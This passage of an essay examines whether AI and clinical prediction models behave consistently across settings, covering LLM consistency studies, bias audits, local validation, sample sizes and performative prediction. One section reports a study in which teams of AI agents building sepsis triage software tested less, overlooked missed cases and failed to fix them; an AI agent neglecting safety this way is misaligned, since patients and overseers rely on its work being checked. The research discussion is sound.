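A hospital that adopts the second version of Epic's sepsis model has to match every input to its own records and train the model on past visits. The hospital could instead give a language model the notes as staff wrote them and a page of instructions. The page could state which definition of sepsis the hospital uses, who is on duty at night and when a nurse may call a doctor. If a rule changed, staff would only need to edit a sentence. A rural hospital with too few sepsis cases to train a model could do this as easily as a large one.

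In research, some language models already work across different tasks and record formats. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) describes a model that takes a patient's record and a question in plain language, such as whether the patient will later need organ support, and returns a probability. The same model answers questions about medicines, procedures, infections and death, and it accepts records that differ in length and style. *EHR-R1* (2025) presents a language model for health records that its developers tested on an unfamiliar dataset with a different format and tasks. Without further training, it ranked patients more accurately than general and medical models of similar size.

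Using the same model also makes it easier to share knowledge. In *Should attention be all we need?*, Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) are mostly sceptical about the trend towards one type of model for every purpose, but they accept that it lets researchers read each other's work and carry techniques from one field to another. Hospitals that used the same model could likewise warn each other about its faults.

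One objection is that the more convenient model may be less accurate. *GLoC-EHR* (2026) compares models on three hospital prediction tasks and reports that language models with no training on the task did far worse than every trained model. Asking them to reason step by step made their rankings worse. The gap matters less to a hospital that has no trained model to use instead, though some local data would still help. *MedJev* (2026), an evaluation of untrained medical predictions, recommends also measuring how much the predictions improve after recalibration, which uses a small local sample to adjust the stated probabilities.

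Fishman and Hancox-Li raise a different objection, that general-purpose models make the portability trap worse. If a model is supposed to work everywhere, an organisation is more tempted to save money by leaving out the experts who know what the data mean and when an output looks wrong. Giving the model instructions doesn't remove the need for these experts, because somebody has to know what to include. An outsider writing instructions for UCHealth would probably not have known that some nurses entered vital signs hours late.

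The case for instructions also assumes that a model will act on the local facts that matter and ignore everything else in the text.

### Relevant and irrelevant features

Dong and colleagues divide any situation into two parts, x and z. The relevant features, x, affect how good each possible action is for the person relying on the model. The irrelevant features, z, are everything else about how the situation is presented. In their example of a language model evaluating loan applications, x includes income, credit history and debt-to-income ratio, while z includes biographical detail and the tone of the writing.

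A model's behaviour is portable if it depends only on x. Let π(x, z) be the probabilities with which the model chooses each action. Behavioural portability then requires

π(x, z) = π(x, z′) for every x and any two descriptions z and z′.

Suppose an applicant earns $4,000 a month, pays $1,000 towards debts and has never missed a payment. A bank's model approves the loan 90 percent of the time when the application is a list of figures, but 70 percent of the time when the same figures appear in a chatty letter about a divorce. That behaviour is not portable. Now suppose another branch of the bank refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 20 percent of income. This applicant's payments are 25 percent, so a model given the rule should refuse the loan. The rule is relevant to the decision, so a model that changes its answer because of it can still be portable.

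If there is exactly one best way to treat each case, a model that treats two descriptions of the same case differently must be wrong about at least one of them. Portability is therefore necessary for good decisions, but not sufficient, since a model that refused every applicant would be perfectly portable. The argument doesn't hold when two actions are equally good. If the lender is indifferent between approving and refusing a borderline applicant, irrelevant details can change the model's decision without making the lender worse off, although the applicant might still object.

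Which features are relevant depends on the institution. The number of children an applicant has may be irrelevant to a lender but central to a welfare agency. Someone at the site therefore has to decide which features are irrelevant before anyone can test whether a model ignores them.

### Seven economic games

Dong and colleagues used seven games from experimental economics, in which the payoffs are explicit, to test whether language models behave alike across settings. For each game, they produced 40 descriptions that told different stories but kept the same rules and payoffs. They then varied the sums involved and had each model play many times.

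The researchers next fitted a simple regression that predicted the language model's choices from x alone, using its choices under several of the descriptions. They fitted a second regression to its choices under a description they had left out of the first, then used both regressions to predict further choices under that description. If the story had no effect on the language model, the two sets of predictions should be nearly the same.

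They measured the mismatch by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. In the loan example, the approval probabilities are 0.9 and 0.7, so the distance is 0.2. In the experiment, each distribution covers pairs of a predicted choice and an actual choice. If the distance is 0.2, the two regressions' average scores can differ by at most 0.2 under any rule that scores these pairs from 0 to 1.

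The mean distance was 0.349 for four models: a small and a large version of Meta's Llama 3.1, Google's Gemma-3-12B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano. The distance varied much more between games than between models.

| Game | What the player decides | Mean distance, four models | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery choice | Which gamble to take | 0.052 | 0.049 |
| Beauty contest | What number to guess, when the target is a fraction of the average guess | about 0.20 | 0.129 |
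| Normal form | Which of two moves to make, given a table of payoffs | about 0.20 | 0.049 |
| Public goods | How much to pay into a shared fund | 0.464 | not tested |
| Ultimatum | How to divide money when the other player can reject the offer | 0.480 | not tested |
| Dictator | How much to give a player who has no say | 0.525 | not tested |
| Trust | How much to hand to a player who may keep it | 0.525 | not tested |

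Models were most consistent when choosing between gambles, which they can compare by arithmetic, and least consistent in games about generosity and trust. But some of the stories' details may be relevant. Many people would give more to a colleague than to a stranger even if the sums at stake were the same, and would not consider that a mistake.

The figure of 0.349 is an upper limit on how far an average score could move, not the share of choices that the wording changed. A small change in a prediction can count as much as a large one. The effect looks smaller on another measure in the same study. Knowing which description a model had read explained an extra 7.6 percent of the variation in its choices when it answered directly, and 3.4 percent when it reasoned in writing first.

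### Five kinds of writing

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested how five models answered questions when the surrounding task changed. The researchers told each model that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or gave it no writing task. The model reasoned briefly in that context and then chose between two options. The study collected more than 1.2 million choices.

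Some questions asked which of two countries had, for example, cooler people or a higher life expectancy. Changing the kind of writing significantly altered Llama-3.3-70B's choices in 37 percent of comparisons, while paraphrasing did so in 10 percent and changing the randomness setting in 5 percent. A developer who tested only paraphrases would therefore underestimate how much the model's answers can vary.

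The models were not neutral even without a writing task. Compared with their own averages, all five favoured richer countries of the Global North when they had no task, and countries of the Global South when they were writing a video script.

In other questions, models chose between outcomes such as averting a death, receiving money or stopping an AI from being shut down. The researchers used these choices to calculate a utility score for each of 50 outcomes, with "no change" set at zero. The broad order was stable across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings. But on average, 61 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

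The ratio of two utilities gives an exchange rate. If preventing a death has a utility of 6 and gaining a million dollars has a utility of 2, the model values preventing the death three times as much as gaining the money. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, so a rate of 3 in one context could be about 7.4 in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, but in none of them when writing a news article.

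The 2.47 figure compares the two most extreme of the five contexts. Between a typical pair, the shift was about 1.55-fold. Exchange rates also become unstable when one of the utilities is close to zero, which probably explains some of the largest shifts.

The kind of writing may also be somewhat relevant, since someone who asks for a Reddit post may want a more provocative opinion than someone who asks for a news article. Trhlik and colleagues did not separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in its prediction of what the user expects. User expectations are a less convincing explanation for changes on factual questions, since the country with the higher life expectancy is the same in every kind of writing. Yet the choices changed significantly in 31 percent of comparisons on the two more objective questions, about life expectancy and democracy.

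### Whether stronger models are steadier

The two studies' findings on stronger models seem to conflict. Dong and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, was close to the best of the other models in all three games it played. Trhlik and colleagues found that, of their five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest, was the least sensitive.

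DeepSeek-R1 played only the three games in which the other models were steadiest, so its results do not show how it would handle generosity or trust. When the researchers asked the other four models to reason step by step, the mean distance fell from 0.373 to 0.326 overall and by 80 percent in normal-form games. It rose by 21 percent in the ultimatum game, perhaps because the models reasoned about fairness in ways that depended on the story.

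Whether Claude appears more sensitive to context than Llama-8B depends on the measure. Between two contexts, an outcome moved by an average of 2.6 places in Claude's ranking and 2.7 in Llama-8B's, but 33 percent of the changes were statistically significant for Claude and only 12 percent for Llama-8B, whose choices may have been noisier. Claude's exchange rates clearly varied more, shifting by a median factor of 3.68, compared with 1.69 for Llama-8B.

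The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models are steadier when a question has a right answer and less steady when it doesn't. The games fit this pattern, but Claude's answers about countries do not. Its choices changed significantly in 14 of 20 comparisons (70%) on life expectancy and democracy, but in only 19 of 40 (48%) on subjective questions such as which country had better "vibes".

In tests, the best newer models are very consistent on simple questions, though not perfectly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 136 sets of four closely related tasks, such as counting objects in a picture. The stricter score in the table counts a set only if the model gets each of the four tasks right on all four attempts.

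| Model | Correct on a single attempt | Sets with all 16 attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

When one of the top 12 models failed any of the four versions in a set, it usually failed only one. Even a strong model's success on one version of a task is therefore limited evidence that it will succeed on another.

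The test probably overstates how often these models fail in ordinary work, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one earlier model had got wrong. About 73 percent of wrong answers came from misreading images, so a lender that supplied only text would see fewer errors. Each task also has a correct answer, so the results are weak evidence of whether late-2026 models make steadier judgements of value.

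### From tests to real tasks

None of these experiments closely resembles a real loan office. Few people ask a model to weigh deaths against dollars while writing a video script, and a lender could require every applicant to use the same form, which would remove much of z before the application reached the model.

In a more natural test, Trhlik and colleagues had nine models write freely on 100 topics and scored the texts for emotion and personality. The models' ranking changed with the kind of writing, but the median difference between them was only 0.3 percentage points. Still, many application forms have a free-text box, and a lender cannot anticipate every irrelevant detail applicants will include.

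Bias tests raise a similar problem. Developers often measure bias with short artificial questions, while buyers want to know how a model will treat people in a particular task. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) checked whether a model's answers to such questions predict its behaviour in realistic tasks. They gave seven models three abstract tests of gender bias about occupations, such as asking whether "he" in an ambiguous sentence refers to the physician or the secretary. They also had the models write bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary users and exercises for people learning English.

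The abstract tests were no better than chance at identifying the least biased model for the writing tasks. Among three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three abstract tests, but it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons on the writing tasks. A random choice would be right in three of nine on average. Results also differed between writing tasks, so a result for bedtime stories would not have predicted the result for language exercises. The evidence covers only seven models, which are now old.

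Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, found a similar pattern in newer models, including GPT-5.2. They ran ten bias tests on ten models. Eight of the tests detected gender bias about occupations, but their rankings of the models from most to least biased agreed no better than chance (0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1). Since only nine models had scores on all eight tests, the study can rule out strong agreement but not weak agreement.

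The direction of gender bias depended on the format. Models tended to favour women when they had to choose between two equally qualified candidates, but tended to follow male stereotypes when they wrote open-ended descriptions of people. An employer could therefore find opposite biases in the same model when using it to choose candidates and to write about them.

A single irrelevant sentence can also change the result of a bias test. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose "he" or "she" for a person of unknown gender, such as a mechanic who has repaired a customer's car. In some versions, an earlier sentence used a pronoun for the customer, which gives no information about the mechanic's gender.

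Without the extra sentence, four of the five models' choices correlated with common stereotypes about who does which job. With it, these correlations weakened and mostly disappeared, and in most models the customer's pronoun became the best predictor of the mechanic's. Simple repetition of the earlier pronoun could not explain all of this, because in 19 to 52 percent of sentence pairs, depending on the model, the choice still depended on context after accounting for such overall shifts. All five were fairly small open models, and the study did not test people on the same sentences.

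Other evidence suggests that artificial tests can work if they stay close to the intended task. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) audited sixteen models on twelve tasks and found that bias measured on synthetic data correlated strongly with bias measured on real-world data. This need not contradict Lum and colleagues, because they changed the task, while the audit compared two sources of data. An employer might reasonably test a hiring model on invented résumés, but the model's score on a pronoun puzzle would be weaker evidence of how it treats applicants.

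### Agents in teams

Organisations increasingly use language models as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a file editor, and sometimes put several agents in a team. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found across 12 tasks that teams behaved less ethically than single agents using the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why.

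In one task, agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 people to reach the safety goal, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents therefore could not meet both goals. The study compared how a single agent and a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model, balanced the two.

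With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was only about 1 point lower. When the agents built a news recommender and had to trade off avoiding misinformation against attracting views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between teams and single agents, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Neither a test of a single agent nor a test of a team on another task would have predicted these results.

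Teams and single agents had the same goals and patients, so the difference came from how the work was organised. Each programmer in a team received one part of the software and tended to stay within it. Users often want an agent to keep to its assigned task, but this can leave nobody responsible for whether the whole system is safe. Teams using Mythos Preview were less likely than single agents to test the finished software, to notice that it missed sepsis cases, or to try to fix the problem when they did notice it.

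Across the five models, the average gap on the sepsis task was 24 points, which shrank to 4 once the analysis accounted for these three behaviours. The researchers used another Claude model to identify the behaviours in the agents' transcripts. It had to support each finding with a quotation, but it also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its findings. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

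Some obvious remedies, including a group chat and having agents review each other's work, were unreliable. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped more. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The combination brought the sepsis teams back level with single agents. On the news task, it nearly closed the gap for four models, but teams using Claude Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind.

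Both software tasks forced a choice between safety and a business goal, so the gap might be smaller in work where the two do not conflict. All the teams used Anthropic's models, and teams built on other companies' models may respond differently to the same remedy.

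## Testing a model again at each site

A hospital can find out how a model performs on its own patients by testing it there before anyone relies on it and at intervals afterwards. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues call this recurring local validation. They want it to replace external validation, because a good result on one or a few outside datasets does not guarantee that a model will work elsewhere.

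In this scheme, a hospital first runs the model on its past records. It then runs the model in silent mode, where it scores current patients and the scores are stored without being shown to staff. Developers use the data from this period to adjust the model, and the hospital repeats the tests for as long as it uses the model. The idea comes from machine learning operations (MLOps), the discipline of running and updating models at scale, where such testing is routine. A cautious hospital would add a period of supervised use between silent mode and full launch, which the scheme leaves out.

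### The case against a single outside test

Developers sell the same model to hospitals with very different patients and routines. Many models rely on what Youssef and colleagues call operational inputs, which describe how staff deliver care. They write that if a model for predicting readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to question how that was possible.

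In *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning* (2020), Futoma, Simons and colleagues had already argued that broad generalisability is often the wrong goal. In their hypothetical example, hospital A builds a model that identifies patients at risk of a contagious infection, which helps staff prevent outbreaks. Hospital B, a rural partner, adopts the model and gets poor results because it lacks hospital A's programme to control antibiotic use. Futoma and colleagues see no reason for hospital A to stop using a model that works there. Hospital B could still copy how hospital A prepared its data and trained, tested and monitored the model. They accept that generalisability matters when researchers want to learn about a disease, since local practices should not affect the answer.

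*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reaches a similar conclusion because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. One of its examples is a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78, though much of this apparent skill came from facts about the hospital. When researchers compared patients who were alike in age, pain and other personal characteristics, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When the patients also matched on hospital details such as the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, which is close to chance.

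One test is not enough even in a single place, because a model's predictions can become less accurate over time. EuroSCORE predicts the risk of death after heart surgery. In Great Britain and Ireland in 2001, it predicted an average risk of 5.6 percent, and 4.1 percent of patients died. By 2011, it predicted 7.6 percent, and only 2.8 percent died. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, so a hospital that tracked only that measure would have missed the growing overestimate.

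*Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals* (Sun et al., 2022) provides some direct evidence that a training method can transfer between hospitals better than a trained model. Sun and colleagues used one automated procedure to train separate models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at three German hospitals. The average AUROC was 0.948 on past records and 0.942 in live use. When they ran each hospital's models on live data from the other two, the average fell to 0.863. These figures are for predictions made at discharge, which is too late to help during the stay. For predictions made at the end of the day of admission, the live average was 0.831. The labels came from each hospital's own diagnosis codes, so differences in coding may explain part of the fall between hospitals.

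These arguments support local testing, but they do not show that it should replace external validation. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* recommends both, with external validation in many places to measure how much performance varies. A hospital choosing between several products cannot install them all, so results from similar hospitals would help it decide which one to try.

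### Past records and silent running

A test on past records is quick because the outcomes are already known, but live data can differ unexpectedly from stored data. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that failed in the hospital that built it, Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children. The model uses ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys will need surgery. On images held back from the original data, its AUROC was 0.90. In a silent trial from August to December 2020, its AUROC was 0.50 and it flagged every kidney.

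The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and more often had the obstruction on the right side. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, which had changed from JPEG to PNG. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before running the model, the AUROC rose to 0.85. They then retrained the model on the original and new images, and it reached 0.91 in a second silent trial.

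The old records could not have revealed this fault because they contained only JPEG files. The silent trial exposed it without affecting anyone's care. The second trial also mattered, because retraining produces a new model, and the data used to adjust a model cannot test it independently. Youssef and colleagues recommend adjusting the model after the silent period but do not mention a second silent test before launch.

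McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, note that a silent trial can also help a hospital choose an alert threshold, check fairness locally and test whether the software fits into its existing systems. Few hospitals seem to use silent trials this fully. Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, found 75 such evaluations published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported measures such as the AUROC, but far fewer described checking the outputs against what local clinicians established about the patients. There were no formal guidelines for running a silent trial.

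Local validation can assess a model's clinical usefulness, as Youssef and colleagues say, but only once staff see the model's output. Running the model silently, with its output hidden from staff, cannot show what they will do with it.

### How many cases a hospital needs

Suppose a hospital has 5,000 admissions a year and 7 percent of the patients have sepsis, which makes 350 cases. It wants to know the model's sensitivity. If the observed sensitivity is p and the number of cases is n, the 95 percent margin of error is approximately

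1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

The 4,650 patients without sepsis do not help with this estimate. The table shows the margins when p is 80 percent, for the whole hospital and for a subgroup with a tenth of the cases.

| Patients in the test | Sepsis cases | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital, one year | 350 | 4 points |
| Whole hospital, one quarter | 88 | 8 points |
| Subgroup, one year | 35 | 13 points |
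| Subgroup, one quarter | 9 | 26 points |

A year of data therefore gives a useful estimate for the hospital as a whole, but the true figure for the subgroup could plausibly be anywhere between 67 and 93 percent. If the model caught 70 percent of cases in the subgroup and 80 percent of the others, a year of data would show a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. Testing more often makes each result less precise, so a hospital that checks every three months will notice a sudden collapse sooner but will struggle to tell a gradual decline from chance.

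*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* cites a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. This hospital would need a silent period of three and a half to seven months to collect that many sepsis cases. Collecting that many from the subgroup alone would take three to six years, and by then the patients and the software would probably have changed.

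The Toronto study reports that the model had a sensitivity of 100 percent for girls in the second silent trial, with a confidence interval of 100 to 100 percent. But the data contained only six observations of obstructed kidneys in girls. Even if these came from six unrelated patients, a standard exact calculation would put the lower limit at about 54 percent. Kwong and colleagues cite the subgroup results as evidence of the model's safety, but six observations are too few to support that claim.

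Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, studied this problem with simulated patients, so they knew which gaps between groups were real. How often a gap was statistically significant correlated more strongly with its size relative to the smallest gap the data could detect (a rank correlation of 0.78) than with its size alone (0.56). An audit may therefore flag a modest gap in a large group and miss a worse one in a small group. Roy and colleagues note that a clean result can mean that there is no disparity, that the audit examined the wrong features, or that the group was too small, and the printed output looks the same in all three cases.

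They also tested an automatic monitor that adds up deviations over time and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. Its false alarms and missed shifts depended much more on which simulated patients were in the sample than on the disease. They conclude that an alarm limit tuned on one group of patients does not transfer to another, so a hospital would have to check the monitor locally as well as the model.

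### Combining results from several hospitals

Ten hospitals like the one in the example would together have 350 cases a year in the subgroup, enough to reduce the margin of error to 4 points. However, the pooled figure describes the average hospital, and any one hospital may be far from the average.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes a test of a model for predicting Covid deaths on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. On average, 65 patients died for every 100 deaths the model predicted. But the 95 percent prediction interval, the range of likely results in a new place, ran from 23 deaths to 189. A hospital that relied on the average would expect the model to overestimate deaths, but there it might greatly underestimate them.

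Statisticians often compromise by taking a weighted average of the local and pooled results. The weight on the local result is

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true values across hospitals and s is the standard error of the local estimate. Suppose the model catches 21 of 35 cases in one hospital's subgroup, or 60 percent, compared with 80 percent across all the hospitals. The standard error is 8.3 points. If τ is 5 points, w is about 0.27 and the combined estimate is about 75 percent.

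This estimate is usually more accurate than either figure alone, because a surprising result from 35 patients is often partly luck. But it is least reliable for a hospital that really is unusual, since the formula pulls its result towards the others. Pooling also requires the hospitals to define sepsis the same way and use the same model. Hospitals that have each adjusted the model to their own patients can pool evidence about the method, but not about any single model.

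### Which hospitals can do the testing

Much of the work is determining which patients had the condition. If a reviewer needed 15 minutes for each record (an invented figure), checking all 5,000 admissions would take 1,250 hours, well over half of one person's working year. A hospital can save time by reviewing every flagged patient and a random sample of the rest, or by having a computer apply a fixed definition to the records. But sampling makes the estimate less precise, and with an automatic definition, any errors in the records carry over into the results.

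Surveys suggest that testing is common but uneven. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health describes a study of 2,425 American hospitals that answered the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey. Healthcare Dive reports that 65 percent used predictive models. Of those, 61 percent had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44 percent had tested them for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins and members of larger health systems were more likely to do both. In the 2024 survey, the share testing most or all of their models rose to 71 percent for accuracy and 57 percent for bias. Forty-one percent of independent hospitals tested most or all of their models for accuracy, compared with 76 percent of hospitals in a system.

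A more recent but much smaller survey, UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026), covers 25 executives and reports that 92 percent of health systems evaluate AI products from outside suppliers before using them. That figure includes many kinds of evaluation. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*, some organisations ran formal test cases while others held limited pilots, and only 11 of the 25 had a data platform or other environment for testing such products. Some found testing difficult because the AI was built into a supplier's platform or they could not easily run it on their own data. UPMC, a health system that has developed its own testing platform, lists limited resources, too little time and a shortage of specialists among the main barriers to adopting AI.

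Less is known about testing after launch. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a study that found only 9 percent of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after launch. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on deployed models, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire them.

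The hospitals least able to test a model often have the most reason to buy a ready-made one. Automation could help them. The German hospitals used a tool that let the supplier's engineers prepare the data, train the models and check them against set criteria for each department, without local data scientists. But the supplier is then testing its own product. A larger health system or a university could run the same tests for a small hospital, but somebody would have to pay for the work every time the model or the hospital changed.

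### Loosening supervision in stages

Utah is trying staged use in a pilot that began on October 5, 2026. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes an AI from Nolla Health that can prescribe acne treatment without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the AI's decisions after it makes them, and then they check a weekly sample.

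Introducing the AI in stages limits the harm from early mistakes while collecting evidence. The stages are more likely to reveal common errors than rare ones. A mistake that the AI makes with one patient in 100 has a 63 percent chance of appearing among the first 100 patients. For a mistake that affects one patient in 1,000, the chance is about 10 percent, rising to 39 percent by the 500th patient. That may be acceptable for acne creams, but a drug with dangerous side effects would need longer stages.

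Approvals from the first stage may overstate how often physicians agree with the AI, because a physician who sees the AI's choice before deciding may be more likely to approve it than to choose it on their own. To measure this effect, physicians could write their own prescription for some patients before seeing the AI's.

Under recurring local validation, a clinic in another state would go through the early stages itself before moving to weekly checks, even if Utah's first 500 patients had done well, because its own patients might describe their symptoms differently or take other medicines. It could reasonably shorten those stages if its patients and procedures were similar to Utah's.

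### When a prediction changes the outcome

Once staff act on a model's output, its accuracy becomes harder to measure. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to go into septic shock. Without extra treatment, 40 of the flagged patients and 10 of the others would go into shock. Staff at one hospital don't act on the alerts, while staff at another treat every flagged patient and prevent 30 of the 40 cases.

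| | Nobody acts on the alerts | Staff treat every flagged patient |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who go into shock | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Other patients who go into shock | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
| Alerts that appear correct | 40% | 10% |
| Shock cases that the model flagged | 80% | 50% |

The model is equally good at both hospitals, but it looks much worse at the one where it prevented 30 cases of shock. An administrator who judged it by these records might switch it off.

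Computer scientists call this performative prediction. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) defines a prediction problem as performative if the prediction influences the distribution of people and outcomes. In ordinary machine learning the data come from a fixed distribution D, but in performative prediction they come from a distribution D(h) that depends on the model h in use. The word "performative" comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who used it for utterances that aim to bring about an action, according to *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024).

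The problem is older than machine learning. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who thought that any authoritative economic forecast would change people's behaviour and so invalidate itself. Later scholars replied that a forecast can in principle match the outcome it causes, as long as the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. For example, suppose that when a model announces a risk p for a group of patients, staff respond so that the actual risk becomes

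g(p) = 0.40 − 0.30p

If the model predicts a 31 percent risk of shock, about 31 percent of the patients go into shock, and the forecast is correct. If it predicts 100 percent, staff do everything they can and only 10 percent go into shock. The least accurate forecast is the best one for these patients, at least until staff learn to distrust it. Because a more accurate forecast can be less useful, a hospital has to decide whether its monitoring should measure accuracy or usefulness.

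Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. Futoma and colleagues note that many deaths in intensive care follow a decision to stop treatment. If doctors stopped treating a patient because a model predicted death, the prediction would count as correct even if the patient could have survived. A harmful model could then appear accurate, just as the useful sepsis model appeared inaccurate. Both effects can occur at once with sepsis, because alerts may also help produce the label, as could have happened in the 2026 test of Epic's model.

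Retraining on such records can make outcomes worse. In the table, the flagged patients at the second hospital appear to have had a risk of only 10 percent, a distortion that *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* calls "performative bias". A new model trained on those records would give similar patients low scores, staff would stop treating them early, and the 30 prevented cases would return. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites research showing that naive updating can degrade models in such settings. This is a serious problem for recurring local validation, which relies on updating models with local data.

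#### Checking patients who did not get extra treatment

One remedy is to test the model only on patients who received standard care, because their outcomes show what happens without the model's influence. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) explain in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* that this can mislead, because doctors mostly give extra treatment to people with high scores, so those left on standard care are not typical. Which patients are left also changes as doctors come to trust the model more or less, so the AUROC among them could fall even if the model is as good as before.

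Feng and colleagues instead compare patients who have the same predicted risk. Suppose the model gives 100 patients a risk of 40 percent. Doctors treat the 80 who look sickest, and 2 of the other 20 (10 percent) go into shock. This does not prove that the model overestimates the risk, because the doctors left the healthiest-looking patients untreated. But if doctors choose patients in the same way the next year and the rate rises to 25 percent, something has probably changed, though with only 20 patients the rise could also be chance.

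The method works if doctors' choice of whom to treat distorts the results by the same amount over time, or if treatment depends only on the score and other recorded facts that the analysis accounts for. It can fail if doctors' unrecorded reasons for treating people change. If growing trust in the model leads doctors to treat nearly everyone with a high score, very few untreated patients remain, and the hospital may take much longer to notice that the model has deteriorated.

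Updating a model can also help. Feng and colleagues applied their method to a model that predicts nausea after surgery. The fixed version triggered an alarm during the Covid pandemic, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated. The method requires separate data for updating and monitoring, so a small hospital must again divide its few cases.

#### Withholding some alerts at random

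A hospital could avoid these assumptions by hiding the alerts for a random share of patients, as the trial in Dane County hid the risk scores from the judge in half of the cases. The patients with hidden alerts would show how accurate the model is when its alerts don't affect treatment, and comparing deaths in the two groups would show whether the alerts help. If the hospital in the sample-size example hid alerts for 10 percent of patients, that group would have only about 35 sepsis cases a year, and the margin would again be 13 points. If the alerts save lives, some patients may also die because their alerts were hidden.

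Introducing the model ward by ward, in random order, would reduce the ethical problem. The wards still waiting would serve as the comparison, and every ward would eventually get the alerts. The comparison ends when the last ward starts, so the hospital would then have to rely on less certain methods, or withhold alerts again after a major update.

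## Documentation, design choices and deployers' duties

By the time a hospital or court tests a model locally, a developer has decided what it predicts and from which data, and the purchaser has usually chosen the product. Other responses start earlier, with the decision to build or buy a model, the information supplied with it, and the legal duties of those who sell and use it.

### Five questions for a court

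Selbst and colleagues turn their five traps into questions for designers and suggest asking them in reverse order. A county court considering a pretrial risk tool that another county already uses can ask much the same questions.

The court would first ask whether it needs a tool at all. Selbst and colleagues want researchers to compare a proposed tool with the existing human process and with policies that would make a score unnecessary. In Kentucky, the 2011 recommendation changed judges' decisions even about defendants they could already see were low risk. For such defendants, a plain rule in favour of release might achieve as much as a score. The court has no choice if a statute requires a tool, as Pennsylvania's does for sentencing.

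The court would then ask how the tool might change the court's own work. Selbst and colleagues recommend "what if" scenarios, such as a change of government, and pilot studies to see whether judges follow the tool's recommendations. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia responded so differently to risk scores that a court could hardly predict its own judges' response from another court's results. It would have to run its own pilot before deciding whether to adopt the tool.

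The third question is whether the tool can accommodate what fairness means in that county, including a defendant's chance to object. Selbst and colleagues suggest an interpretable model and a formal procedure that lets a defence lawyer challenge the score because the data are wrong or the client's circumstances are unusual. They also want designers to consult the people a tool will affect. But consultation may not produce agreement. Buyl and De Bie cite studies in which people disagreed about what makes an algorithm fair, and their opinions depended heavily on whether the decision had favoured them.

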